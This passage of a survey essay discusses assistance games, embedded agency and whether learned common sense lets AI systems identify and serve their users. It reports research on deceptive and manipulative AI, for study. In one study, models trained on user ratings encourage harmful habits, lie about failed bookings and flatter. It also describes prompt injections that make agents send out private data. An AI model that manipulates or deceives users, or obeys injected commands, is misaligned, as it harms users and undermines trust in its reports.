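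Demski doubts that translation is the right goal. There may be no good translation, in which case he wants the AI to fail gracefully rather than act on the least bad one. He suggests that an AI should use whatever model the person believes is good at tracking what she cares about, much as we might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed someone is even if we can't understand the psychiatrist's theory of depression. The AI has to track the truth as the person conceives of it, because if it only had to agree with her own estimates, it could succeed by fooling her.

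Under this proposal, R could use the panel once the owner trusted R's judgement of warmth more than her own. R's record on m1 and m2 wouldn't give her much reason to trust it that much, because a robot that measured the air and one that measured her skin would have done equally well every evening so far.

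## Whether learned common sense answers the objections

A person hired to help in the kitchen would know, without a theory of embedded agents, that the cat isn't the owner, that somebody who can't reach the coffee may still want it, and that drugging people doesn't help them. If a machine could learn the same things, perhaps nobody would have to define the boundary between the owner and the rest of the world. Rohin Shah defended this view against John Wentworth in the comments under *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*. Researchers can now test parts of it on language models, which learn about human life from enormous amounts of text.

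### Having common sense and using it

Shah argued that most of the tasks people want machines to do require common sense, so developers will build machines that have it, and that common sense already handles most of Wentworth's cases, perhaps all of them. He thought developers would still have to make sure that the machine uses its common sense when it interprets instructions and that it doesn't try to deceive people. He expected that researchers would probably solve the first problem, since giving instructions in ordinary language might work as it does with human assistants. Deception seemed to him mostly unrelated to embeddedness, and he saw it as an everyday category that people can try to detect, even though nobody could prove theorems about it.

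Wentworth agreed that people have good intuitions about these cases. But being able to solve a problem doesn't mean knowing how to put the solution into a form a machine can use. He thought designers would need a theoretical breakthrough first, and he doubted that machines would acquire the right kind of common sense by default.

Shah gave two reasons to expect machines to learn common sense. First, people seem to learn it, since toddlers are often too literal, and he saw no obvious reason why a machine couldn't. Second, common sense helps with prediction. Someone who hears "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce" will better guess the number in the bag if they know that people exaggerate. If he turned out to be wrong, he would mainly conclude that current methods won't produce very powerful AI, because most tasks need common sense.

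Wentworth then argued more specifically that some parts of common sense are useful for almost any goal, so a machine will learn them whatever its goal is. He thought these parts weren't enough to handle human values, and that the parts that would be enough aren't useful for every goal. His example was the robot whose objective is whatever is typed on the keyboard, no matter who types it.

Shah saw this as a point about motivation, since such a robot has common sense but no reason to use it in interpreting its goal. He hoped to train machines that would use it. As in his exchange with Flint, he thought the difficulty was making a machine want to help, so the argument turned to how training would lead a machine to use its knowledge.

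### The policy that predicts the keyboard

In Shah's rough picture of training, people give the machine instructions and approve or disapprove of its actions. This produces a policy that picks the most approved action for each instruction it was trained on. Many policies do that, and they can behave differently on new instructions. Shah found it plausible that the most natural one would predict what a real person would think of each action and choose the one that person would think best. In practice, he would also add inspection tools and train the machine on cases designed to make it fail.

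Wentworth replied that the answer depends on what "natural" means. If it means most accurate at prediction, the most natural policy is a detailed simulation of a human at a keyboard, including the physical setup that produced the data. That policy has all the faults of keyboard input, so a machine can't solve a problem by predicting what a person would type if the person couldn't solve it by typing.

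Shah answered that this policy is too complex for training to find. Predicting what someone wants takes much less computation than simulating the room they are in.

In the bridge example, the 20 wrong labels in 1,000 counted against the intended meaning by about 141 bits, which a perfect simulation of the room would save. A preference for short programs therefore favours the simulation only if it adds fewer than 141 bits to the program, and no simulation of a room is that short. With a billion labels and the same error rate, the simulation would still be favoured if it added up to about 18 megabytes.

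Shah accepted this limit, saying that his picture isn't robust to unlimited scaling and that the literally most predictive policy doesn't work. He was making an empirical prediction and didn't claim to have a good solution on paper. As people train more powerful systems, they may see evidence that his picture is right, and basic instruction-following could then be enough. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

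Their comparison leaves out policies between the two extremes. Suppose that all 20 mistakes came from tasks whose results the person couldn't see, and that she approved every such task because the machine's report sounded good. The short rule "she judges by what she can see" then predicts every mistake and saves the same 141 bits without simulating anything. A machine with common sense already has the concepts in this rule, so it needs especially few bits to specify it. Complexity may therefore not protect people from policies that use a few simple facts about what raters notice, even though it protects them from policies that simulate the room.

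### Turner and Demski on whether training needs a target

Alex Turner, a CHAI researcher, questioned whether designers need to specify exactly what they want. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarizes his criticism of a common three-step plan: capture what people want in a loss function (the score that training minimizes), train the AI with it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing that objective. Turner thought each step contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

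His essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, also argues from the human case. He favours the theory that people's values grew out of the reward circuitry in their brains without matching what that circuitry rewards. If so, insisting on an exact match between an AI's objective and its values rules out the only method known to have produced human-compatible values.

Turner applied the same idea in a discussion with Abram Demski about wireheading. He thought that the easy and hard problems both rest on the mistaken belief that a trained agent seeks reward. In his view, reward shapes an agent's thinking as a chisel shapes stone, so designers should ask which sequence of rewards will give the agent good values of its own. He was confident that skilful use of human feedback could do this.

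Demski conceded that reinforcement learners don't by definition try to seize control of their reward. His concern was that no feedback can train an agent out of doing so. An accurate model of whatever gives the rewards will predict them at least as well as any other model, so training will never penalize the agent for using it. He also wanted a theory of both what to teach and how to teach it. For instance, designers might penalize a machine whenever it tampers with its own reward circuits. That would still leave it free to manipulate the people who give the rewards. Designers who had first tried to describe what they were teaching would be more likely to notice this gap.

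Turner replied that if a machine comes to care about making diamonds before it knows anything about its training, later rewards may have almost no effect on what it cares about, though he said this wasn't a rock-solid rebuttal. Demski tentatively disagreed, because some theoretical work on neural networks suggests that a piece of data has much the same effect whenever it arrives. He allowed that this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner thought Demski's argument proved too much, since an AI that already cared about diamonds could set its own learning rate to zero, after which no reward could change it.

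They left this unresolved. Even if Turner is right that training can work without a formal target, designers still have to recognize whether it gave the machine good values, and Demski's example describes how they might fail to do so. Experiments can at least show what some kinds of feedback do to a model that already understands people fairly well.

### Models trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. Simulated users, played by other language models, talked to it and rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, let the new version talk to users, and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 opening situations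 of four kinds:

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful habit, as if to a therapist | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A harmful choice that the user then enjoys | To leave out the drawbacks |
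| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues then made the first situation more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement. The model learned to pick out these users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

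A calculation shows why training can produce such a narrow effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 with every user, while encouragement scores 1 with the susceptible 2% and 0 with the rest. Being honest with everyone averages 0.8, and encouraging everyone averages 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart can encourage only the susceptible users and average 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.804. This is only 0.004 more than being honest with everyone, but it is the highest possible average.

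Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about success and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same on them as the original.

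These results support Shah's claim that the problem is motivation rather than knowledge, but they also count against the hope that training will fix the motivation. The model could distinguish susceptible people from others and used this to earn ratings. In the booking task, it exploited users' inability to see a failed tool call, a strategy similar to the short rule about what raters notice. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

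The experiment had no human participants, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ratings were unrealistic, though they point to a concurrent study in which real raters were misled at lower stakes. The models are also small and old, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Paid raters should be harder to target than users because a model usually has no information about them as individuals. Turner could add that the training was not skilful, but the filter was an attempt at greater skill, and the researchers were surprised at how little it achieved.

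### Telling the user's words from other text

A language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, web pages it has opened and its own earlier reasoning. Special markers label each part with a role, such as user or tool, and the roles carry different authority. A model should follow a user's request but treat a web page only as information.

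In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds. They placed identical passages under each role label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then labelled text written in the style of a user as the output of a tool. In three models, the classifier gave this text a 79% to 88% probability of being the user's. In another test, they labelled a whole conversation as the user's, and the parts that sounded like the model's own reasoning still registered as its reasoning.

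They also tested how models respond to such text. An agent had to summarize a web page that hid a command, written as if it came from the user, to send private data elsewhere. Most models followed the command in 0–2% of attempts, and one followed it in 26%. When the page also imitated the model's own reasoning, the rates rose to 56–70%. Across 1,000 attempts of this general kind, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where it measured the most. These rates may be out of date, because the models included OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which newer systems have overtaken.

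This resembles the case of the cat on the keyboard, since in both a machine credits a person with input from somewhere else. The analogy is limited, because the cat isn't trying to sound like its owner and its keystrokes carry no label, whereas the models had a correct label and didn't go by it. Common sense may even contribute to the mistake. People often recognize a speaker by their manner, and a model that has learned to do so will be easy to fool with an imitation.

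Correct use of the labels wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the labels don't always identify the person. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examines the messages sent to language models by coding agents, which are programs that use these models to write and run software. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text into messages labelled as the user's, and sometimes insert replies labelled as the model's. Anyone relying on these labels to identify the user could credit her with words she never wrote. In the latest request captured from each agent, the user's own prompt made up less than 0.1% of the text.

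Her words can also be lost. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes agents that drop a user's instructions when they shorten the record of a long session. A better model wouldn't solve this, because it can't obey an instruction it never receives. These are small engineering faults that developers can fix, but they support Wentworth's point that nobody can simply declare one stream of input to be the person.

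### How far ordinary instructions go

Shah's prediction that ordinary language would simply work holds up well when the instruction is explicit. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports that two versions of GPT-5.6 never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs of office tasks. In 30 of those runs, the agent still had an unfinished item when it learned from a tool's output that using the forbidden tool would count towards its target. It set the item aside every time. Common sense here includes knowing that a target doesn't override a rule, which a robot that maximizes keyboard numbers would not know.

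Agents follow vaguer instructions less well. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a randomized trial, compares an agent's behavior with its developers' instructions in conversations meant to help people reflect. The agent changed the length of its replies and the amount of advice it gave when the instructions changed. Its developers also asked for gently challenging questions, but it challenged people only 1.2% of the time, and more than half of the participants finished all four activities without being challenged. The agent presumably had some idea of what a gentle challenge is. The trial doesn't show whether another prompt would have worked.

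The hardest case is an instruction that leaves something out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) analyses 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary, and an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project itself. The researchers then built tasks in which the user doesn't know some of the requirements but an agent can discover them from the code and how it runs. The success rates of eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the models received a partial instruction instead of a full one. Feedback over four attempts didn't close the gap.

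A human programmer would lose points too, so the size of the drop alone doesn't measure a lack of common sense. But assistance games describe this situation, where H's words are only evidence about θ. Models that follow complete instructions very well can still be poor at inferring θ from incomplete ones.

Agents also fail in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 130 of them, the model did something the user didn't intend, and in 76 of those it may have pursued a different goal altogether. Because the reports cover only problems, they don't show how often agents succeed.

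### The interface around present agents

An agent that avoids a forbidden tool has a further advantage over a robot in a kitchen because someone has given it a list of tools. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how designers build most current agents around this kind of interface. A language model writes text, including requests to use tools. Ordinary software, called the runtime, carries out the requests, returns the results as text, stores memories, enforces permissions and decides when to stop. The runtime also puts together the model's prompt, which includes the user's goal.

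The paper calls the division between model and runtime a Cartesian cut. Critics of assistance games object to a different boundary, the one between the human and the robot's world. Both sides of the Cartesian cut belong to the machine, and the user may be on neither. The paper contrasts this design with the brain, where prediction, memory and movement control work together without passing everything through a narrow stream of symbols.

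The interface still matters for interpreting the evidence. Developers can log what passes through it, restrict the agent's tools and run risky actions in isolation. Part of an agent's good behaviour may therefore come from its surroundings, as with the assistant in *AssistanceZero*, which couldn't act outside the game. The interface can also hide a model's capabilities, and apparently trivial changes to a prompt's format can change the model's behaviour considerably.

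*The Cartesian Cut* predicts that this division will weaken as developers train models on the results of their actions. Models will then learn for themselves when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors, and developers will have fewer places outside the model where they can intervene. If so, past good behaviour behind a strong interface becomes weaker evidence about later systems, for the same reason that Shah's picture isn't guaranteed to hold under unlimited scaling.

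### Where people have no common sense to copy

The experiments bear most directly on channels and on motivation. They also make it hard to maintain that a capable model wouldn't know what a human is. Learned common sense also helps with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that we can't infer anyone's wishes from behaviour without some normative assumption. People often write about what others want and where they go wrong, and a model can learn these judgements from the text. Designers who rely on them are still making an assumption, but doing so is far easier than writing down every human bias by hand.

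The objection about changing values remains almost untested. Williams and colleagues call what their models did "feedback gaming" rather than tampering because the models exploited flaws in how users gave ratings without changing what the users valued, though the mathematics allows either description. Common sense rules out giving an owner the drug that makes her prefer project A. It helps less with flattery, persuasion or a slow drift in her tastes, because thoughtful people disagree about which of these changes to respect, and a machine that learned all their beliefs would still find that disagreement.

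The experiments also don't test whether a person and a machine come to interpret each other's signals the same way, as an optimal CIRL pair does. A user may phrase requests differently once she knows how her assistant interprets them, and the assistant then has to interpret the new phrasing. Human assistants manage this with people, but nobody has much experience of doing it with a machine more capable than they are.

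Learned common sense helps least with the room with the infrared panel. Even a perfect model of how people use the word "warm" might not determine whether the word applies there. A sensible human assistant would ask the owner, but she may not have decided yet, and how the assistant asks could affect her decision.

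## Formal models that do not fix the boundary in advance

In an assistance game, the designer decides who the human H is, what her actions are, where her values lie, and how her description of the world matches the robot's. Some theorists have tried to build models in which a modeller can redraw the line between an agent and its world, or a machine can work it out. Such a model has to settle these four matters in another way or leave them open. Most of these models were built to explain agents in general, so they handle some of the four better than others.

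### Many ways to divide the same kitchen

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat the boundary as one way among many of looking at the world. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

A is the set of the agent's options, and E is the set of the environment's options. The dot is a function that takes one option from each set and returns the world that results. A small frame can be written as a grid, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns and the resulting worlds in the cells.

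Suppose that four worlds are possible in the kitchen. Call them cc, ct, tc and tt, where the first letter stands for the tin that comes down (coffee or tea) and the second for the drink in the cup. The obvious frame has the owner choosing the tin and the robot R choosing the drink:

| | R makes coffee | R makes tea |
|---|---|---|
| Owner takes the coffee tin | cc | ct |
| Owner takes the tea tin | tc | tt |

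The same four worlds also fit this frame:

| | R makes the cup match the tin | R makes them differ |
|---|---|---|
| Owner settles on coffee in the cup | cc | tc |
| Owner settles on tea in the cup | tt | ct |

Here the owner determines the drink, and R determines whether the tin matches it. There are six such frames, ignoring the order of rows and columns. Anyone who knows how arms and kettles work will find the second frame silly, but the list of worlds does not rule it out. A modeller must use that outside knowledge to identify which part of the kitchen is the human.

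The theory is more helpful in defining the human's actions. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* replaces outputs with "controllables", the facts that an agent can both bring about and prevent, whatever the environment does. In the grid, a fact is controllable if at least one row lies entirely inside the set of worlds where the fact holds and another lies entirely outside it. The owner in the first frame controls which tin comes down but not what ends up in the cup. Under this definition, it matters less whether a person's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she speaks, since she can make both happen.

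If R sees the tin before it acts, it has four options instead of two: always make coffee, always make tea, follow the tin, or do the opposite. The owner still controls only the tin, because R might choose any of these. But if the modeller assumes that R follows the tin, three of the four columns disappear, the owner's two rows become cc and tt, and she controls the drink as well. What she controls therefore depends on what R is like.

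The frame also represents the blocked shelf correctly, provided the modeller thought to include a column in which R stands in front of the coffee. In that column, the tea tin comes down whichever tin the human reaches for. She can therefore no longer guarantee the coffee tin or prevent the tea tin, so she controls neither.

A theorem in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* bears directly on Wentworth's worry about the keyboard. The paper defines an agent as able to observe a fact if, for any two of its policies, it also has a policy that copies one when the fact is true and the other when it is false. It proves that no agent can observe anything it controls, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose R could force the coffee tin down or keep it on the shelf, whatever the owner did. If R could also observe whether the tin comes down, it would have a policy of keeping the tin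 on the shelf in exactly those worlds where it comes down, which is a contradiction. So a robot with full control over its owner's signal cannot, in this sense, observe it. Garrabrant and his co-authors also define committing, in which an agent gives up some of its options. If R commits never to touch the tins, it can observe them again.

Frames can also change their level of detail, using a function p that maps each detailed world to a coarser one. If the coarse description records only what is in the cup, both of the owner's rows in the first frame become "coffee, tea". Identical rows count as a single option, so she has no choice left to make, and a modeller working at that level would see R and no human. Moving from coarse to detailed is harder, because many detailed worlds can correspond to one coarse world. The theory also takes p as given, so frames can express the problem of matching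 descriptions but do not solve it. In the heated room, for example, p would have to specify whether m3, the state with cold air and warm skin, belongs under "warm".

Rohin Shah presented the theory in the Alignment Newsletter as an alternative to assuming a sharp line between an agent and its environment. He also noted that dividing a team into its members' frames can leave it unclear who else can act. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button. In Alice's frame, Bob is part of the environment, so the environment sometimes presses the button. Bob's frame looks the same as hers. Nobody could tell from the two frames whether a third person, Charlie, can also press it. R would have the same trouble telling from the owner's frame whether there is a guest in the kitchen.

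Cartesian frames deliberately omit values, since they describe what an agent could do and not what it wants. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for later work and think utilities would be easier to add. But the modeller would have to add the utility function, and the robot would still have to find the right one.

### An agent that the world computes

A Cartesian frame still has an agent that chooses freely. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go to the other extreme and let the environment do all the computing, including the agent's. Programmers pick an initial program π₁ of at most $\tilde l$ bits and put it into the world. After that the world runs it, alters it or destroys it according to its own laws. The best program is

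$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The term ρ is the programmers' best estimate of how the universe works, and it gives the probability of each next state π_t of the region they are watching, given the earlier states. The function u scores each history between 0 and 1, and γ_t sets how much each moment counts. The formula has no terms for actions or observations.

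Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that all follow one simple rule. If $\tilde l$ is 100, the programmers can fill a 10-by-10 square of cells, choosing from about 10^30 patterns. Suppose a small part of the square is the agent's "heart", and u is 1 for as long as the heart keeps its shape. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy it. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it might need to sense and dodge gliders. The pattern may also drift away from its original square, and the boundary between it and the rest of the grid may soon blur or vanish.

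Leaving the boundary open also makes guarantees harder to get. If environments can read an agent's code, then for every agent, some environment gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

The owner of the kitchen would be another pattern in the grid. No cells are marked as her hands, and no channel runs between her and R. If the programmers wanted R to serve her, they would have to write a function u that identifies her pattern and scores outcomes by what she wants, so they would have to solve two of the four problems before R exists. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework lets people discuss formally, but they don't try to answer it.

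Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring's model still needs a designer who stands outside the world and compares all the candidate programs. Orseau and Ring nearly concede this, writing that only the processes that determine the initial program, such as the programmers, have genuine choice, and that the programmers are also part of the environment. Comparing programs from outside also lets them avoid the puzzles of an agent that reasons about itself, because they score every program by how it would fare and take the best, whether or not that program reasons about itself. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

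### Universal agents that predict themselves

A less drastic approach keeps AIXI's machinery but stops treating its actions as given from outside. Wyeth and Hutter analyse "joint AIXI", which predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence. Each action then becomes evidence about the world. If hypothesis $\nu_i$ starts with weight $w_i$, its weight after history h and action a is proportional to

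$$w_i\, \nu_i(h\,a)$$

so a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the action well.

A robot that treats its own actions as evidence about what its owner wants can badly overestimate how often it will be right. Suppose it considers two worlds equally likely. In one, the owner wants coffee and the robot makes coffee 90% of the time. In the other, she wants tea and the robot makes tea 90% of the time. The robot will reason that if it makes coffee, she probably wants coffee, and that if it makes tea, she probably wants tea. It therefore expects a 90% chance of being right whichever drink it makes. If it actually chooses by a process that neither hypothesis describes, it may be right only half the time.

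Wyeth and Hutter prove a related failure in a very simple environment, which returns whatever bit the agent sends. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule, although standard AIXI learns it and a person would see it at once. No computer could produce these sequences, and joint AIXI's own policy might never produce them either, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice. Joint AIXI's probabilities can sum to less than 1, because some of its programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also show that after a standard rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether the same is true for environments that involve chance remains open, and they think it unlikely.

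They are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, which uses reflective oracles so that its hypotheses can include its own behaviour. They call it excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a randomized procedure can approximate it. But because it still assumes unlimited computing power, they can't say how it would treat improvements to itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this work. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each containing the agent and everything around it, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent can therefore learn something about others that resemble it by learning about itself. The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If q is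 the probability that the other player does the same as you, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5 − 4q, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7. A player that treats its choice as independent of the other's will always defect.

The paper proves that a preference for simple universes favours such resemblance, because a universe that uses one piece of code for two agents takes fewer bits to describe. The researchers also prove that agents whose hypotheses include the true universe end up close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this state, each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. The researchers use reflective oracles to build agents whose hypotheses include the true universe.

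An assistant trained on human writing resembles its owner in some ways, so it could reasonably use itself as evidence about her. But this would also encourage R to assume that she classifies the room with the infrared panel as it does, though nothing in her behaviour supports this. These agents also still send actions and receive percepts from fixed lists. Self-prediction lets an agent model its own future behaviour as part of its universe, but it doesn't identify which of the other patterns in that universe is the owner, or what she wants.

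### Asking which computations are running

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel reject the split between agent and environment more thoroughly. The laws of physics give no observer a special place, so a robot that starts from its own observations needs both those laws and "bridge rules" that specify where in the universe its camera is and how particles determine its pixels. Kosoy and Appel argue that bridge rules do harm beyond making hypotheses longer.

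An agent like AIXI, which describes the world in pixels, has to take fairly seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black, because that rule is short in its language. In the language of physics, a towel thrown over the camera is a complicated arrangement of matter, so a law that singled it out would be long and implausible. An agent that takes its own existence for granted also can't favour a theory for explaining how the agent came about. Hypothetical simulators could manipulate such an agent too. If another being might be simulating R's surroundings, and the simulation has simpler bridge rules than the real world, R may become convinced that it is in the simulation and act as the simulator wants.

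Their replacement describes the universe from nowhere in particular. A hypothesis has two parts: what the physical world is like, and what every program on a long list would output. In symbols it is

$$\Theta \in \square(\Gamma \times \Phi)$$

Each element of Γ assigns an output to every program, and each element of Φ is a physical state. Different hypotheses may use different sets Φ, so the model does not fix a vocabulary for physics in advance. The box means that Θ is roughly a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such beliefs are called infra-Bayesian, and an agent that holds them judges each plan by the least favourable distribution in the set.

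An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running by checking whether the world would look different if a program had a different output. It extends the belief to triples (y, α, x), where x is the physical state, y gives the true outputs of the programs, and α is the set of all output assignments that cannot be distinguished from y by the physical facts.

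Suppose a program represents the owner's choice of drink, its possible outputs are "coffee" and "tea", and the physical description covers only the tins. If the coffee tin comes down when the output is "coffee" and the tea tin when it is "tea", the output can be inferred from the tins, so α contains only the true output and the program is running. If R is blocking the coffee, the tea tin comes down in both cases, so α contains both outputs and nothing about the tins shows that anyone is choosing. A fuller description would include the owner's brain, where the program still makes a difference.

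This test needs the sets of distributions because, with ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform breaks down and almost every program counts as running all the time.

Kosoy and Appel assign value to computations too. An agent that wants diamonds cares whether the universe runs the computations that simulate the physics used to define diamonds. Since the list of programs stays the same when the physics changes, the agent doesn't face an ontological crisis. This is the most ambitious answer here to the problem of matching two descriptions, but it assumes somebody can express the goal as a computation. The owner's "warm" would have to become a program that returns an answer for m3, and she may not have one.

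The theory also allows an agent only values under which an additional running computation never makes things worse. Such an agent couldn't prefer an empty universe to one that contains only a mind in pain, though many people would. Kosoy regards this conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory, and has said that every way she knows of to resolve it requires accepting something philosophically strange. When she and Appel published the theory, they had worked out its basic properties for finite sets and a fixed time horizon, but hadn't proved that an agent built on it would learn well.

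### Finding the user among the programs

Kosoy's proposal for assisting a person, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), builds on this theory. She later revised the proposal under the name "physicalist superimitation". PreDCA is the only one of these models that is meant to identify the human.

It begins with a measure of how well a program pursues a goal. For a program G and a utility function U,

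$$g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*)\,\big]$$

Here G* is the policy the program actually follows, ξ is a distribution over the policies it might have followed, and ⌈G⌉ is the program's boundary, the place in the world where its inputs arrive and its outputs leave. The formula takes the probability that a policy drawn from ξ would do at least as well as G* under U, and converts it into bits. Subtracting K(U), the length of the shortest description of U, penalizes contrived goals.

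Suppose someone shuffles the two tins every morning, and for ten mornings the owner reaches for the coffee, whether it is on the left or the right. Suppose also that describing "coffee" takes 6 bits.

| Goal | Random policies that do at least as well | g | K(U) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get coffee | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | 6 bits | 4 |
| Get tea | All of them | 0 bits | 6 bits | −6 |
| Make exactly these ten reaches | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | At least 10 bits if the order is irregular | 0 or less |

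The measure implies that the person wants coffee, and it rules out two of the accounts that troubled Armstrong and Mindermann, one in which she wants tea but is anti-rational and one in which she wants to do exactly what she does. It can rule these out because it builds in the normative assumption that agents tend to be good at achieving their own goals.

The protocol then has three stages:

1. R looks for "precursors", agents that could have prevented R from existing by acting differently. The person who pressed the start button is one. So is her cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and perhaps so are distant aliens that could have invaded Earth.
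2. R narrows down the list. It can require that a candidate was able to affect it very quickly, as someone in the same room could, and it can compare candidates with a rough model of a human drawn from cognitive science.
3. R infers the user's utility function from what she did before R existed, and acts to maximize it. If several candidates remain, it combines their utility functions.

In PreDCA, the user's relevant actions are all in the past, so R gains nothing by seizing her keyboard or changing her mind. PreDCA aims at her starting values, which has the usual drawback that a later change of heart doesn't count. R must also reconstruct the past from photographs, furniture and other traces, which people can destroy or fake. Defenders answer that a sufficiently capable AI would notice the forgery, since events leave many traces. A critic doubted that enough traces would survive if someone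 blew up a lot of things at once.

The boundary also remains in the formula, as ⌈G⌉, though R now assigns one to each candidate program instead of receiving a single one from its designers. The rough model of a human is also specified by hand. The idea of a precursor fits a researcher who switches on her own AI better than it fits a household robot, whose precursors include the engineers who built it and the courier who could have dropped it.

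Another objection is that some choices of ξ favor an absurd goal. Suppose ξ assigns equal probability to all policies, and the owner reaches for the coffee only 90% of the time. Over a large number of choices, the goal "get coffee" scores about 0.53 bits per choice, while "do exactly what this person does" scores a full bit. If describing the person takes a million more bits than describing the wish for coffee, the second goal scores higher overall after about 2.1 million choices. That isn't many, because a policy covers every situation a person might face. A different ξ might avoid this result, but the designer would have to choose it well.

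### Whether theory of this kind would make systems safer

Orseau and Ring hoped for an equation whose solution might lead to real intelligent machines. The models are still far from that goal. Orseau and Ring say that people greatly lack insight into ρ, the universe in which an agent would have to live, and that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backwards from earlier ones because it hides the loop of action and observation. Shah's objection to embeddedness arguments also applies to these models, since a definition that nobody can compute adds little if machines learn from ordinary experience who their users are.

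Defenders of PreDCA reply that a safety proposal should be judged by how it works at very high levels of capability. They argue that a system too weak to carry out the proposal is also less dangerous, and is more likely to fail randomly than to pursue a harmful goal competently. Critics answer that a real system can't search through every policy or hypothesis. It has to use shortcuts, and the process that finds good shortcuts could also favour ones that serve ends of their own. Kosoy is counting on a future theory of learning with provable guarantees to deal with this problem, but at least one critic thought this assumed away the hardest part.

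The critics seem right about guarantees. Cohen argued that an ideal agent's failures should reappear in competent approximations of it, which is plausible because an approximation needs only one way to fail. A guarantee, though, has to hold under every shortcut the approximation takes. So results about ideal agents are more useful for identifying risks than for showing that a design is safe.

Some of these models may already apply as warnings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that current AI agents are built on models that predict their own actions and the world's responses together, which makes them more like the paper's embedded agents than like AIXI. If so, researchers could test today for a counterpart to the robot that takes its own coffee-making as evidence that its owner wants coffee. The counterpart would be an assistant that makes an arbitrary choice early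 in a task, later finds that choice in its record, and concludes that the user wanted it.
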